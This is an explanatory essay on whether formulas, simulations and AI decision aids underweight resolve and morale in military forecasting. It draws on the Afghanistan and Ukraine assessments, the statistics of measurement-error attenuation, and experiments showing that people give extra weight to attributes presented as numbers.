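# Do data-driven decision aids underweight resolve, morale and other hard-to-measure factors?

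## The question and its terms

Governments and armies use formulas, indexes, simulations and, increasingly, artificial intelligence to estimate how strong an opponent is and how a war will go. Critics say that these tools favour what analysts can count, such as troops, tanks, strikes and money, over what they cannot, such as whether soldiers will stand their ground, whether a population believes in its government, and how much loss a leadership will accept. The Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz made a similar complaint about two centuries ago, when he scorned theories of war that ignored what he called moral values.

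Two American misjudgements have revived interest in this question. In 2021 US officials expected the Afghan government and its army to outlast the American withdrawal by six months or a year, but both collapsed before the withdrawal was complete. In early 2022 officials expected Kyiv to fall to Russia within days, but it did not fall. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Worldwide Threats* (2022), Senator Angus King told the heads of US intelligence that within twelve months they had overestimated the Afghans' will to fight and underestimated the Ukrainians'. King granted that will is much harder to assess than the number of tanks.

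Counting equipment may explain both errors, because an analyst who ranks armies by their equipment will overrate a well-supplied army that does not want to fight and underrate an outgunned army that does. RAND (2018), a US research organisation that studied the subject for the Army, described the pull of "the tangibles" as almost irresistible, and added that most predictions of will to fight are themselves based on counts of things like tanks, troops and bodies.

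The two cases do not fit the suspicion neatly. O'Brien finds in *The Russia-Ukraine War* that experts dismissed Ukraine's chances of resisting and also grossly overestimated the Russian military. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the senators that analysts had missed Russia's lack of sergeants, leadership training and effective doctrine. These factors are also hard to count, but they are different from the will to fight.

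### The terms

A decision aid is any formula, index, simulation or AI system whose output informs a human decision. The term covers a table of troop ratios as well as a chatbot that summarises intelligence reports. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross uses a narrower term, "decision support systems", for computerised tools that display or analyse information or propose options. It notes that these tools do not make decisions but often influence the people who do. Harm can therefore come from a poor aid or from a person's misuse of a sound one.

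A hard-to-measure factor affects outcomes but can be observed only through noisy, late or deceptive signs. Analysts usually estimate it through a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it, as desertion rates might for soldiers' willingness to fight. Such a factor may still be measurable, but writers on the subject shift between calling it hard to measure and calling it impossible to measure. Bills (2026), in *The Will to Fight*, states that no quantitative method can effectively analyse a force's willingness to fight, but a few pages later borrows a scale that rates whole societies by how grave a threat they perceive and how ready they are to train and organise for resistance.

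Resolve is an actor's willingness to keep accepting costs to reach its goal. NSI's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), a summary of a talk by the Harvard political scientist Joshua Kertzer, defines it more plainly as the ability to stand firm while others back down. Kertzer treats resolve as an interaction between a situation (the stakes, the costs of fighting, the costs of backing down) and the traits that people bring to it.

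An analyst who infers from a victory that the winner had more resolve, and then cites that resolve as the cause of the victory, has explained nothing. Kertzer (2019), in *Resolve in international politics*, tries to avoid this circularity. In a laboratory experiment and a survey of a nationally representative sample of Americans, he varied the situation and measured people's dispositions in areas of life outside politics. He then studied great-power military interventions from 1946 to 2003, measuring both situation and disposition separately from the result. Resolve still mattered, and dispositions mattered especially. The historical part covers great powers that chose to intervene, whose situation differs from that of a conscript army in its first week of invasion.

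Will to fight is the disposition and decision of soldiers, units or governments to fight and keep fighting. This is one of several possible definitions. Connable, McNerney and colleagues (2018), in *Will to Fight*, a RAND study of military units, found no generally accepted definition of will to fight, morale, cohesion or discipline. Connable (2026), in *From the Editor*, writes that the US Joint force still had no official definition of will to fight as of early 2026. His own research teams drew on more than 200 published works to define it as "the disposition and decision to fight, act, or persevere as needed". He thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will ever build a reliable general model of it.

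Others define it differently. McIntyre (2026), in *Preventing an Unacknowledged Assumption*, defines the military version as a "cognitive capability" to enter and sustain combat. Bills uses another RAND definition, in which soldiers decide to fight, to keep fighting "and to win". Two researchers who code the same battle under different definitions may disagree about what happened, and a definition that includes winning counts part of the outcome as part of its supposed cause.

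Will to fight can also differ between a government and its forces. RAND limits national will to fight to the decisions that governments make once a war is under way, and grades it by how they react to setbacks: some persist whatever happens, some weaken slowly as the odds worsen or the sacrifices grow, and some give up fast. An estimate of national will is not an estimate of military will, because a determined government can have an army that disintegrates, and a good battalion can serve a government that is looking for a way out of the war.

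Morale is the confidence and commitment of a group at a given time, and one component of will to fight. British doctrine, which McIntyre quotes, calls it "a positive state of mind". The historian Jonathan Fennell, in Defence-in-Depth's *They can't kill us all* (2014), objects to definitions that rest on mood or group cohesion alone, and defines morale in terms of motivation and the willingness to act as an authority requires. A researcher using the British definition would survey soldiers' spirits, while one using Fennell's would look at whether they carry out orders. Sir Ronald Adam, the British Army's adjutant general in the Second World War, thought that one could paint morale only with "the impressionistic brush of a Turner", but Fennell uses the North African campaign to argue that researchers can do better.

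Legitimacy is the belief of a population or army that a government has the right to rule, and it is one source of resolve. Drawing on an older study, RAND's researchers trace North Vietnam's tenacity partly to its people's belief in the legitimacy of their leaders, along with religious and political philosophy and an expectation of long struggle. Legitimacy can change much more slowly than morale, over years rather than hours.

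Analysts sometimes leave these factors out on purpose. An article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks gives three reasons for being reluctant to base an assessment of the Russian army on its morale. Morale is hard to judge without firsthand knowledge. It also changes, as in Väinö Linna's novel *Unknown Soldiers*, where the Finnish soldiers who inflicted heavy casualties on the Red Army in the Winter War have become cynical veterans by the next war. Finally, talk of a nation's fighting spirit easily turns into the racial stereotypes that have misled analysts before.

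### What "underweight" can mean

Suppose an analyst forecasts whether a unit will hold its position by computing *a* × (number of tanks) + *b* × (morale score), where the score comes from an unreliable survey. A critic who says this formula underweights morale means that *b* is too small. There are three standards *b* could be compared with, and evidence that it is too small by one standard is often no evidence that it is too small by another.

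A factor's predictive weight is the weight that minimises forecast error, given how well the analyst has measured it. A formula underweights morale by this standard if it omits desertion reports that would have made past forecasts more accurate.

Causal weight is how much a factor itself changes the outcome. An analyst may be right to give little weight to an unreliable morale survey even though a real improvement in morale would do more to hold a position than a hundred extra tanks.

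A factor's decision weight is how much it sways the person or system making the choice. A factor is underweighted when it sways them less than the information warrants. For example, a minister might read that an army has three times as many tanks as its enemy and that its conscripts are selling their fuel, but act only on the tank ratio.

Underweighting can occur in one of these senses without the others. A formula can give morale exactly its predictive weight but far less than its causal weight. It then forecasts well but is a dangerous guide to policy, because an official who takes the small *b* as proof that morale hardly matters might cut soldiers' pay and leave to buy tanks. An aid can also weigh morale correctly while its reader skips the line that mentions it.

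Researchers can measure decision weight with a conjoint experiment, which varies several attributes of a case independently to estimate how much weight people give to each. Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo used this method to study how people judge resolve. They described countries in a crisis, changed features such as military capabilities, stakes, type of government and behaviour in earlier crises, and worked out how far each feature moved people's judgement of which country was more resolved. They also ran experiments on 89 current and former members of the Israeli parliament, 64 per cent of whom had served on its Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee, and Kertzer describes the politicians' assessments as strikingly similar to the public's. Such experiments show what weights people use, but not whether those weights are right, because there is no real crisis to check them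 against. Military capabilities are among the features tested, and if observers take them as a sign of resolve, a tank count can enter the same estimate twice, once as strength and again as determination.

### Where a factor drops out

A factor can disappear at four stages: in the data, in the model, in the task the aid is given, and in how people interpret its output.

Data collection comes first because later stages cannot recover information that nobody collected. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warn that analysts can observe human behaviour only indirectly, that deception and sensor placement skew military data, and that data about war are scarce. Berrier's account of Russia describes a gap of this kind, since his analysts could see the army's reforms from outside but not the "hollow force" within.

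Even with good data, model builders may leave out a factor such as will to fight. Connable and colleagues found that most US military war games and simulations either omit it or include only minor proxies for it. Leaving it out does not make a model neutral. McIntyre points out that in many war games simulated formations respond to every order without hesitation, which amounts to assuming perfect will on all sides.

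The task is easier to overlook. When King pressed Berrier on Ukraine, the general replied that no intelligence assessment had said the Ukrainians lacked the will to fight; the assessments had addressed their capacity. King answered that none had said they had the will, either. Berrier agreed a moment later that will had been "everything" in the war. On this account, the analysts answered the question they were given, but that question was wrong, or at least too narrow, so a better model would not have helped.

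Finally, the person reading the aid's output can underweight hard-to-measure factors. The CSET researchers list automation bias (the habit of accepting a machine's output), confirmation bias and recency bias among the errors users make, especially under stress. Even if a paragraph on desertions makes it through collection, modelling and tasking, the reader can give it less weight than a large coloured number at the top of the screen.

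The remedy depends largely on which stage causes the underweighting. More informants will not help if the simulation has no variable for what they report, and adding one will make no difference if the commander reads only the headline figure.

### Why "systematic" does not mean "in one direction"

An aid systematically neglects resolve if it consistently underweights it. An aid that gives resolve too much weight in one war and too little in the next is inaccurate, but it doesn't have the bias that critics allege. Even consistent underweighting can produce estimates that are wrong in either direction.

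Suppose that real fighting strength equals equipment multiplied by will, with average will set at 1. The US Army's 1993 manual *Operations*, which McIntyre quotes, similarly states that combat power is lacking where will is lacking and that strong will "multiplies" it. Two armies each have equipment worth 100. One has will of 0.4, so its real strength is 40. The other has will of 1.5, so its real strength is 150. An aid that ignores will scores both at 100, which overrates the reluctant army by 60 and underrates the determined one by 50.

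The average of those two errors is only 5 points, so an auditor who looked at average error would find almost nothing wrong. The bias appears only when the auditor compares the errors with each army's will and sees that the aid overrates armies with low will and underrates those with high will. Afghanistan and Ukraine fit that pattern, but two cases would often fit it by chance, and anyone who judges an army's will after seeing how it fought repeats the circular reasoning that Kertzer tried to avoid.

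Neglecting will to fight also would not cause noticeable errors in every war. In *National Will to Fight*, RAND's study of governments, McNerney, Connable and colleagues conclude that when will is evenly matched, superior military capabilities should bring victory or stalemate. In such wars, an analyst who counts tanks and ignores will loses little accuracy.

### What each kind of evidence can show

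Statistical theory can establish how much weight a badly measured factor should have in a forecast and how far that falls below its causal weight, but not what any actual aid does. Experiments on people provide evidence about decision weight. Researchers can hold the information fixed and change only whether it is presented as a number or in words, though the stakes are low and few participants are senior military officers. Researchers can run much the same experiments on language models, though the next model may behave differently.

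Researchers study predictive weight by comparing formulas with experts and by running forecasting tournaments, in which people assign probabilities to real events and are scored afterwards. If people who can consider morale do no better than a formula that omits it, either the omission matters little or people judge morale badly, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone. Running a combat simulation with and without will to fight shows how sensitive the simulation is to that factor, but the result depends on the numbers analysts enter. Statistical studies of past wars can be tested against real outcomes, but will is just as hard to measure in them.

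Historical cases best show at which stage a factor was lost and whether anyone had noticed it at the time. But historians and committees of inquiry tend to choose cases because something went wrong, so these cases are a poor guide to how often that happens. AI systems in current wars come closest to a direct test but are the hardest to examine, because armed forces publish little about what the systems recommended and less about what commanders did with the recommendations.

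## Why a statistical model gives less weight to what is measured badly

Even if an unprejudiced modeller includes will to fight and has records of many past wars, the fitted model will usually give will less weight than it has as a cause of victory. This happens because will is measured with noise, and noise in a factor's measurement shrinks the weight a statistical model gives it. For forecasting, the smaller weight is often the right one.

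### How noise shrinks a weight

Linear regression, the simplest model of this kind, sets its weights to minimize the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. With a single predictor, the best weight is the covariance of predictor and outcome (how much they vary together) divided by the predictor's variance (how widely it spreads around its average).

Write W for an army's true will to fight and u for the analyst's error in reading it, so that the reading is W* = W + u. Let β be will's causal weight, and let the error be random, unrelated to the army's true will and to everything else that affects the outcome. The error then adds nothing to the covariance, which is β × var(W), just as it would be for a perfect reading. But it does widen the spread of the readings, whose variance is var(W) + var(u). Dividing the first by the second gives

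fitted weight = β × var(W) / (var(W) + var(u))

Jerzak and Jessee (2025), in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, call the fraction the attenuation factor. If the error variance is three times the variance of will itself, the fitted weight is a quarter of β. The smaller weight makes sense because an extreme reading is usually partly luck. An army that scores far above average on an unreliable survey is probably only somewhat above average, so a sensible forecast changes by less than the raw score would suggest.

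Resolve also has no natural unit, which makes its weight harder to interpret. Political scientists usually rescale an index of something unobservable so that its variance is 1. Jerzak and Jessee show that the weight is then multiplied by the square root of the usual fraction, so here it shrinks to a half instead of a quarter. The forecasts are the same either way, because halving the spread of the readings doubles their weight. When Jerzak and Jessee corrected real estimates for this kind of error, some relationships became as much as 50 per cent stronger, while in other cases the error was too small to matter.

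### An army with good equipment and little will

Real forecasts use more than one predictor, and the predictors are correlated. Suppose the outcome is Y = M + W, where M is materiel and W is will, so each has a causal weight of 1. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5, perhaps because determined governments also spend more on their armies. The analyst measures materiel exactly but measures will with an error variance of 3. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

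Regression on a large set of such armies gives a weight of 1.4 to materiel and 0.2 to the reading of will. Jerzak and Jessee give the formula for the second number. Once materiel is in the model, the reading is useful only for the part of will that materiel doesn't predict. That part has a variance of 0.75, so the weight is 0.75 / (0.75 + 3) = 0.2, which is 0.8 below will's true weight of 1. Each extra point of materiel comes with half a point of will on average, so materiel's weight rises by half of that 0.8, from 1 to 1.4. The model therefore gives materiel seven times the weight of the reading, although materiel and will matter equally.

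The same spillover occurs outside war. *Teacher bias or measurement error?* (2024) examines regressions of teachers' assessments on pupils' test scores and their families' socio-economic status. Noise in the scores shrinks their weight and shifts some of it onto family status, so teachers can look more biased towards better-off pupils than they are. *MEBoost* (2017), a paper on choosing variables from noisy measurements, adds that error in one predictor can distort the weights on all of them and even reverse a sign. If extra materiel did harm in the example, with a causal weight of −0.2, its fitted weight would be +0.2.

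An army with plenty of equipment and very little will might have M = 2 and W = −2. Its true outcome is 0, the average for all armies. If its will is also measured as −2, the model forecasts 1.4 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.4, the outcome expected of a strong army.

### Why the shrunken weights still forecast best

Restoring will's full weight of 1 in response to that result would increase the mean squared error (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) across the whole set of armies.

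| Forecasting rule | Weight on materiel | Weight on will reading | Mean squared error | Average forecast for the army with M = 2, W = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore will | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| Best weights, error variance 3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| Full causal weights, error variance 3 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Best weights, error variance 1 | 1.29 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1.7 |

Full causal weights forecast the unwilling army correctly on average, but they carry all the noise in the measurement of will into the forecast. Their error is 3.0, compared with 0.75 for a model that leaves will out and 0.60 for the shrunken weights. The shrunken weights improve only modestly on the model without will because will is measured so poorly.

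A more accurate measurement of will reduces forecast error beyond what changing the weights can achieve. Cutting the error variance from 3 to 1 lowers the forecast error to 0.43 and more than doubles the best weight on will. Statistical corrections for measurement error recover the causal weight, which is useful for learning what effect will has. Applying that weight to the same noisy measurement gives the result in the third row of the table. *Prediction in Measurement Error Models* (2024) criticizes researchers for sometimes making "predictions" for cases with error-free data, which is a different task from forecasting with measurements as noisy as those used to train the model.

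Even the best weights produce the same pattern of errors as ignoring will. On average, the model with weights of 1.4 and 0.2 overrates an army by 0.6 for every point its true will falls below the mean, and underrates it by 0.6 for every point above. Errors like those over Afghanistan and Ukraine can therefore come from good weights on poor information as well as from careless weights, and an investigator cannot tell which from the pattern alone.

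### When the best forecasting weights mislead

The argument so far assumes that someone wants forecasts, for armies like those in the data, with readings like those in the data.

Interventions break the first assumption, as when the official cuts soldiers' pay to buy tanks. In the example, an extra point of materiel or of will would improve the outcome by 1, but the weights imply gains of 1.4 for materiel and 0.2 for will. An official who trusted the weights would buy materiel even if a point of will cost only a fifth as much.

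Unusual combinations of materiel and will cause large errors even without any intervention. If both follow bell curves, fewer than three in ten thousand armies with M = 2 have will as low as −2. The model does well on average partly because such armies are so rare. Its error of 2.4 on one of them is about three times its typical error, and armies this different from what their equipment suggests are the ones a government most needs to recognise.

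Fitted weights can also become less accurate when conditions change. Suppose a foreign patron starts to equip armies regardless of their motivation, so that the correlation between materiel and will drops to zero. The old weights then give a mean squared error of 0.92, against 0.75 for refitted ones, because they still include an extra 0.4 on materiel to account for the will that used to come with equipment.

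The quality of the measurements may also change between building a model and using it. In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated medical prediction models in which a predictor was measured one way during development and another way in use, as when a study weighs patients on a scale and a clinic asks them their weight. In some simulations, the mismatch made the predictions so poor that the model was no longer useful to doctors. The same can happen in the armies example. If a modeller fits the weights to careful peacetime surveys (error variance 1) and then applies them to hurried wartime reports (error variance 3), the mean squared error is 0.80. Leaving will out altogether would give 0.75, so including it makes the forecasts worse in this case.

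Measurement error does not always shrink a weight. Luijken and colleagues also consider error that depends on the outcome, as when patients who fell ill remember more about their earlier health than patients who stayed well. Such error can make a predictor seem more predictive than it is. A historian who scores an army's morale after learning that it collapsed may give it a lower score because of the collapse, and a model that uses those scores will give morale too much weight.

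### Omitted factors, penalties and the wrong target

Leaving will out of the model is the extreme case of measuring it badly. As the error variance grows without limit, the weight on measured will falls towards 0 and the weight on materiel rises towards 1.5, its weight in a regression on materiel alone. Statisticians call the extra 0.5 omitted-variable bias. It arises only when the missing factor affects the outcome and correlates with something in the model. A regression without will in effect assigns each army the will typical for its equipment, whereas a war game with perfectly obedient units treats all armies as equally determined.

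Analysts can often measure a factor in only some cases. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) studies this problem in medicine, where doctors may order a test only for patients who already show signs of disease. A model that uses the test is then based on an unusual group of patients, while a model that omits it may not carry over from one group to another. Morale surveys pose a similar problem if they exist mainly for armies that let foreign advisers in. The modeller then has to choose between a model of those armies that includes morale and a model of all armies that leaves it out.

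Many modellers also shrink weights on purpose. There have been few wars, and a model fitted to few cases tends to reflect chance patterns in them, so the modeller adds a penalty for large weights. Ridge regression penalises the square of each weight, which pulls all of them towards zero. Lasso penalises the absolute size of each weight, which can reduce a weak predictor's weight to exactly zero.

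Random error in a reading acts like a ridge penalty on that reading's weight alone. In the example, fitting weights to the noisy reading is the same as fitting them to true will and adding a penalty of 3 times the square of will's weight. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) calls this effect "ridge-type attenuation" and warns that it need not hold for categories. If an analyst sorts units into willing and unwilling, for instance, the errors depend on the truth, because any unit wrongly marked as willing must be unwilling.

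A deliberate penalty therefore falls on a factor that noise has already weakened. Suppose the modeller puts both predictors on a common scale and uses lasso, minimising half the mean squared error plus 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights. Will drops out of the model, while materiel keeps a weight of 1.0. If the analyst had measured will perfectly, the same penalty would have left both factors with a weight of 0.67. Someone who later inspects the model might conclude that will is irrelevant, when it dropped out because it was measured too poorly to survive the penalty.

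Errors in the outcome a model learns to predict can do as much damage as errors in the predictors. Random error in the recorded outcome makes forecasts less certain but does not shrink the weights on average. The damage is worse when the record measures something other than the intended outcome. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, point out that health data measure both predictors and outcomes imperfectly, and that algorithms trained on them can reproduce and even magnify existing errors. A diagnosis enters the records only if the patient sees a doctor and the doctor looks for the disease, so a model trained on diagnoses partly predicts who gets medical attention.

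A military model has the same problem if its builders want to know who will win but train it on the amount of enemy equipment destroyed, because that is what the records contain. If destruction depends only on materiel, the model gives resolve zero weight, however accurately it is measured. More data or testing on new cases will not help, because the new cases contain the same wrong target, and the model may score very well on them.

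### When the other side controls the reading

The errors in measuring resolve discussed so far have been mostly random, but a rival government can influence how others judge its resolve.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational governments fight when war is costly for both sides and both should prefer a settlement that reflects how the war would have gone. One of his answers is that leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that others don't, and have reasons to misstate them. A government may exaggerate its willingness to fight to deter a challenge or win concessions, or hide it to avoid looking like the aggressor or to keep an opponent from preparing.

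Asking the other side about its resolve does not solve the problem. In Fearon's model, state A does not know how costly state B would find a war, and B can announce what it would fight for before A decides how much to take from it. If A took less after a tough announcement, every B would make one, whatever its real resolve. So A learns nothing and makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had kept silent. Fearon uses this to explain why German leaders in 1914 could not just ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia, since the answers would have been useful only if the Germans could have believed them.

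Signals are informative when they are costly. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops abroad and taking public positions that would be politically expensive to abandon. Analysts already count several of these. A model that uses only data on troops and weapons may therefore capture some of a government's resolve indirectly, which is one reason for materiel and will to be correlated. Fearon's argument also applies to military forces, since governments keep secrets about them too, but a satellite can photograph a tank park without its owner's cooperation.

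Deliberate manipulation of data also changes the best weight. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model a decision-maker who relies on data that people can inflate, as websites do to climb search rankings. People inflate the data more when it gets more weight, and some are better at inflating it than others. In the paper's example, the best weight is 1 before anyone games the data. Once people respond, the decision-maker refits the weight repeatedly and may settle at 0.7, where refitting no longer changes it. But the most accurate rule uses a still smaller weight, such as 0.6, because it gives people less reason to inflate. Refitting to the data gathered under that rule would raise the weight to 0.75, so the decision-maker has to resist doing so.

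Suppose an army receives more aid when its commanders report high morale. If a donor relies heavily on those reports, they will become less reliable, so the donor has reason to give them even less weight than their past accuracy suggests. Frankel and Kartik describe their model as deliberately stylised, and it depends on the decision-maker sticking to a rule that looks too cautious afterwards.

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, draws a pessimistic conclusion from Fearon. If both sides can see an advantage, they can build it into a settlement and avoid fighting over it. A crisis must then become a war because of something the participants could not see beforehand, and researchers are unlikely to see it either. Gartzke thinks analysts may get good at predicting crises but will do little better than chance at predicting which ones become wars. His formal proof contained a mistake,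 and his claim is about whether wars start, not who wins them, but it still suggests a limit on what any decision aid can achieve. Analysts can get better at reading resolve, but a government that expects this can change what it shows.

### Rewarding what is easy to measure

If officials use an aid's numbers to reward people, the aid can also weaken the factors it doesn't measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to spend more time on the skills that tests cover and less on curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speech.

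The economists consider an extreme case in which a client can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not how much care goes into the work, and a job done without any care is worthless. For a fixed wage, the contractor will do some work and is willing to divide it as the client asks. If the client offers any bonus for punctuality, the contractor loses money by spending time on care, and so puts all the effort into punctuality and produces nothing of value to the client. The best contract therefore pays only a fixed wage, even if the client can measure punctuality well.

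The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same effort. If doing one makes the other easier, as when maintaining vehicles together also builds trust within a crew, rewarding the measured task can help the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. This is hard to arrange in a battalion, where the same officers are responsible for both equipment and morale.

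If a defence ministry promotes officers for the readiness of their equipment, and work on morale competes for their time, materiel will improve while the will to fight declines. In the example, the correlation between the two might move from 0.5 to −0.5. The best weight on materiel would then fall from 1.4 to 0.6. A ministry that kept the old weights would have a mean squared error of 1.24, about twice the error with refitted weights, and would give its highest ratings to the armies that had put the most effort into what it measured.

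## Experiments on people choosing between numbers and words

A model's weights determine its forecast, but a person decides how to use it, and the format of the information can affect that decision.

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. The researchers filed a hypothesis and analysis plan for each experiment before collecting data. Participants usually chose between two options, each better on one attribute and worse on another. The researchers randomly picked one attribute to show as a number and showed the other in words, icons or a bar graph. People were more likely to choose an option when the attribute it was better on was shown as a number, a tendency the researchers call quantification fixation.

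### Hotels, promotions and donations

In the hotel experiment, 1,000 people chose between a three-star hotel at $100 a night and a five-star hotel at $400. Everyone knew that prices on the booking site ran from $100 to $500 and ratings from one to five. Half saw the rating as a number and the price as a row of cash symbols, and 51.6 per cent of them chose the more expensive hotel. The other half saw the price as a number and the rating as a row of stars, and 33.0 per cent of them chose it.

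That gap could come from a distortion in either group's choices or in both, so the promotion experiment included groups who saw only one format. Participants chose which of two software engineers to promote. One had a 95 per cent chance of advancing and a 70 per cent chance of staying with the firm, and the other had chances of 80 and 90 per cent. When participants saw only numbers, 27.9 per cent picked the engineer more likely to advance. When they saw only phrases such as "almost certain", with a key giving the percentage each phrase stood for, 32.7 per cent did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The share rose to 44.2 per cent when only the chance of advancing was a number, and fell to 21.8 per cent when only the chance of staying was a number, so the distortion came from mixing the formats. A briefing that gives tank counts as numbers and describes morale in words mixes them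 in the same way.

| Choice | Participants | Option | Chose it when its better attribute was the number | Chose it when its worse attribute was the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 1,000 | Better rated, dearer | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Summer intern | 1,000 | Higher management grade, lower calculus grade | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference site | 1,000 | Better connected, less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% |
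| Promotion | 1,000 | More likely to advance, less likely to stay | 44.2% | 21.8% |
| Hiring, for a bonus | 1,000 | Higher maths score, lower angles score | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity, in person | 701 | Better finances, weaker culture score | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| Public park, round numbers | 998 | More benefit, less efficient | 84.1% | 75.0% |
| Charity, national sample | 602 | Better finances, weaker culture score | 56.0% | 25.9% |

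Three of these choices had real consequences. In the two charity experiments, the researchers gave a dollar to whichever environmental charity each participant picked. The second used a nationally representative sample of American adults and produced the widest gap in the table, 30 points. The researchers also ran ads on Facebook and Instagram inviting people to vote on which charity should get $1,000. They hoped for 1,000 voters and got 236. The gap was about 13 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in fifteen.

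In the hiring task, participants chose one of two real online workers and earned five cents for every trivia question that worker had answered correctly. They could see the candidates' scores only on two other games, one called maths and one about judging angles. The maths score was the better predictor of trivia performance. Participants who saw it as a number earned 28 cents on average, while those who saw the angles score as a number earned 26. Participants were drawn to the score shown as a number, which helped them when it was the maths score and hurt them when it was the angles score.

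### Why numbers gain weight

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to what they call comparison fluency, the ease with which people can judge the difference between two values. Subtracting 70 from 90 is quicker than working out how far "likely" is from "highly likely", and the answer feels more certain. If that is right, numbers that are hard to compare should lose their advantage.

The researchers tested whether numbers have less influence when they are harder to interpret, using a vote between two proposals for a park. Some participants saw scores such as 75/100 and 25/100, and others saw the same values as 51/68 and 23/92. With round numbers, the more beneficial project gained 9 points when its benefit was given as a number instead of in words. With awkward fractions, it lost about 6. The *Supplementary Materials for "Does counting change what counts?"* report a repeat with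 different scores, in which awkward fractions only reduced the effect from about 34 points to 25.

As expected, people in the national sample who felt more at ease with numbers also showed a stronger effect. The researchers asked participants how good they thought they were with figures and how useful they found them, and separately tested their skill. The gap was about 10 points wider for each extra point of comfort on a six-point scale, while skill made no detectable difference. Chang and colleagues suggest that discomfort with numbers seems to protect people from the effect, but the evidence is weak. Among participants who were skilled but uncomfortable, the gap was still about 20 points, with a margin of error from −7 to 47.

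The theory got more modest support from experiments that asked people how easy they found each piece of information. Adjusting for the difference in these ratings reduced the gap from 29.5 points to 25.6 in one experiment and from 35.4 to 29.0 in another, so felt ease accounted for between an eighth and a fifth of the effect. Noise in the ratings would make that share look too small, just as noise in a measure of will to fight makes its weight too small. Participants also gave the ratings after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice. Chang and colleagues think the effect probably has several causes.

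The researchers ruled out some other explanations. To test whether people assume that an attribute is measured because it matters, they showed 500 people blank templates for restaurant listings and asked whether cost or travel time mattered more. Cost was chosen by 72.4 per cent of those whose template would show it in dollars and 76.4 per cent of those whose template would show it as icons. The test could exclude only shifts larger than about 10 points, but the gap in the matching restaurant choice was 26 points, so inferred importance can explain at most a small part of it. Apparent precision did not explain the effect either, since a price range of $25 to $45 influenced people as strongly as a single price. Nor did most people misjudge the size of the differences, since 78 per cent correctly said that the gap between two numbers equalled the gap between two bars, and having people make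 that comparison first did not reduce the effect.

The charity results are less secure on this last point. In the national sample, the median participant read a bar filled to 85 per cent correctly but read one filled to 96 per cent as 93. An 11-point advantage in the finance score therefore looked like 8 points when shown as bars, which may partly explain why the gap was so wide. The promotion experiment avoids this problem because participants had a key.

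Evidence from other researchers fits the idea that ease of comparison matters more than numerals themselves. *Adapt/Exchange Decisions Depend on Structural and Surface Features* reviews studies of people choosing between a small reward soon and a larger one later, and reports that people are more willing to wait when the delay appears as a calendar date than when it appears as a number of days. Both formats contain digits, but only the number of days shows at a glance how long the wait is.

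Theories about ease of processing have a mixed record, though. Collins recounts in *The study that just won't die* that 16 later replications found no support for an older, unrelated claim that hard-to-read fonts make people reason better. All 21 experiments on quantification fixation come from the same four researchers, so a replication by another team would be useful. The theory also concerns what people find easy, so it does not predict whether language models, which researchers have tested separately, lean the same way.

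### When a number carries no weight

Older research shows that people can also give a verbal description more weight than a number. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the undamaged dictionary tended to offer more, because students had no idea whether 20,000 entries was a lot but knew that a torn cover was a flaw.

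Hsee calls an attribute easy to evaluate if people can tell how good a value is without comparing it with anything. Such attributes dominate when people see options one at a time. Harder attributes gain weight when people see the options side by side, because they can then use them. This can happen even when both attributes are numbers. In another of Hsee's studies, one programmer had written 70 programs in an unfamiliar computer language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) report the salaries that participants offered. Participants who saw both programmers offered the experienced one $33,200 and the one with better grades $31,200. Those who saw only one offered $26,800 to the experienced programmer or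 $32,700 to the other.

The same reversal appears with political candidates. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) lists an example collected by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which one candidate would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanour conviction, and the other would create 1,000 jobs and has a clean record. People tend to favour the first when they compare the two, and the second when they judge each alone.

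Hsee (1998) even found people valuing less over more. Participants who saw only one set of dinnerware judged 24 intact pieces more favourably than 31 intact pieces with a few broken ones added. This finding has held up fairly well. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), presented at a conference, described a replication with 403 participants that found the effect in all three studies listed. The effect was larger than the original in one study and smaller in the other two, by more than half in one of them. The replication found weaker support for the reverse preference when people saw the options together.

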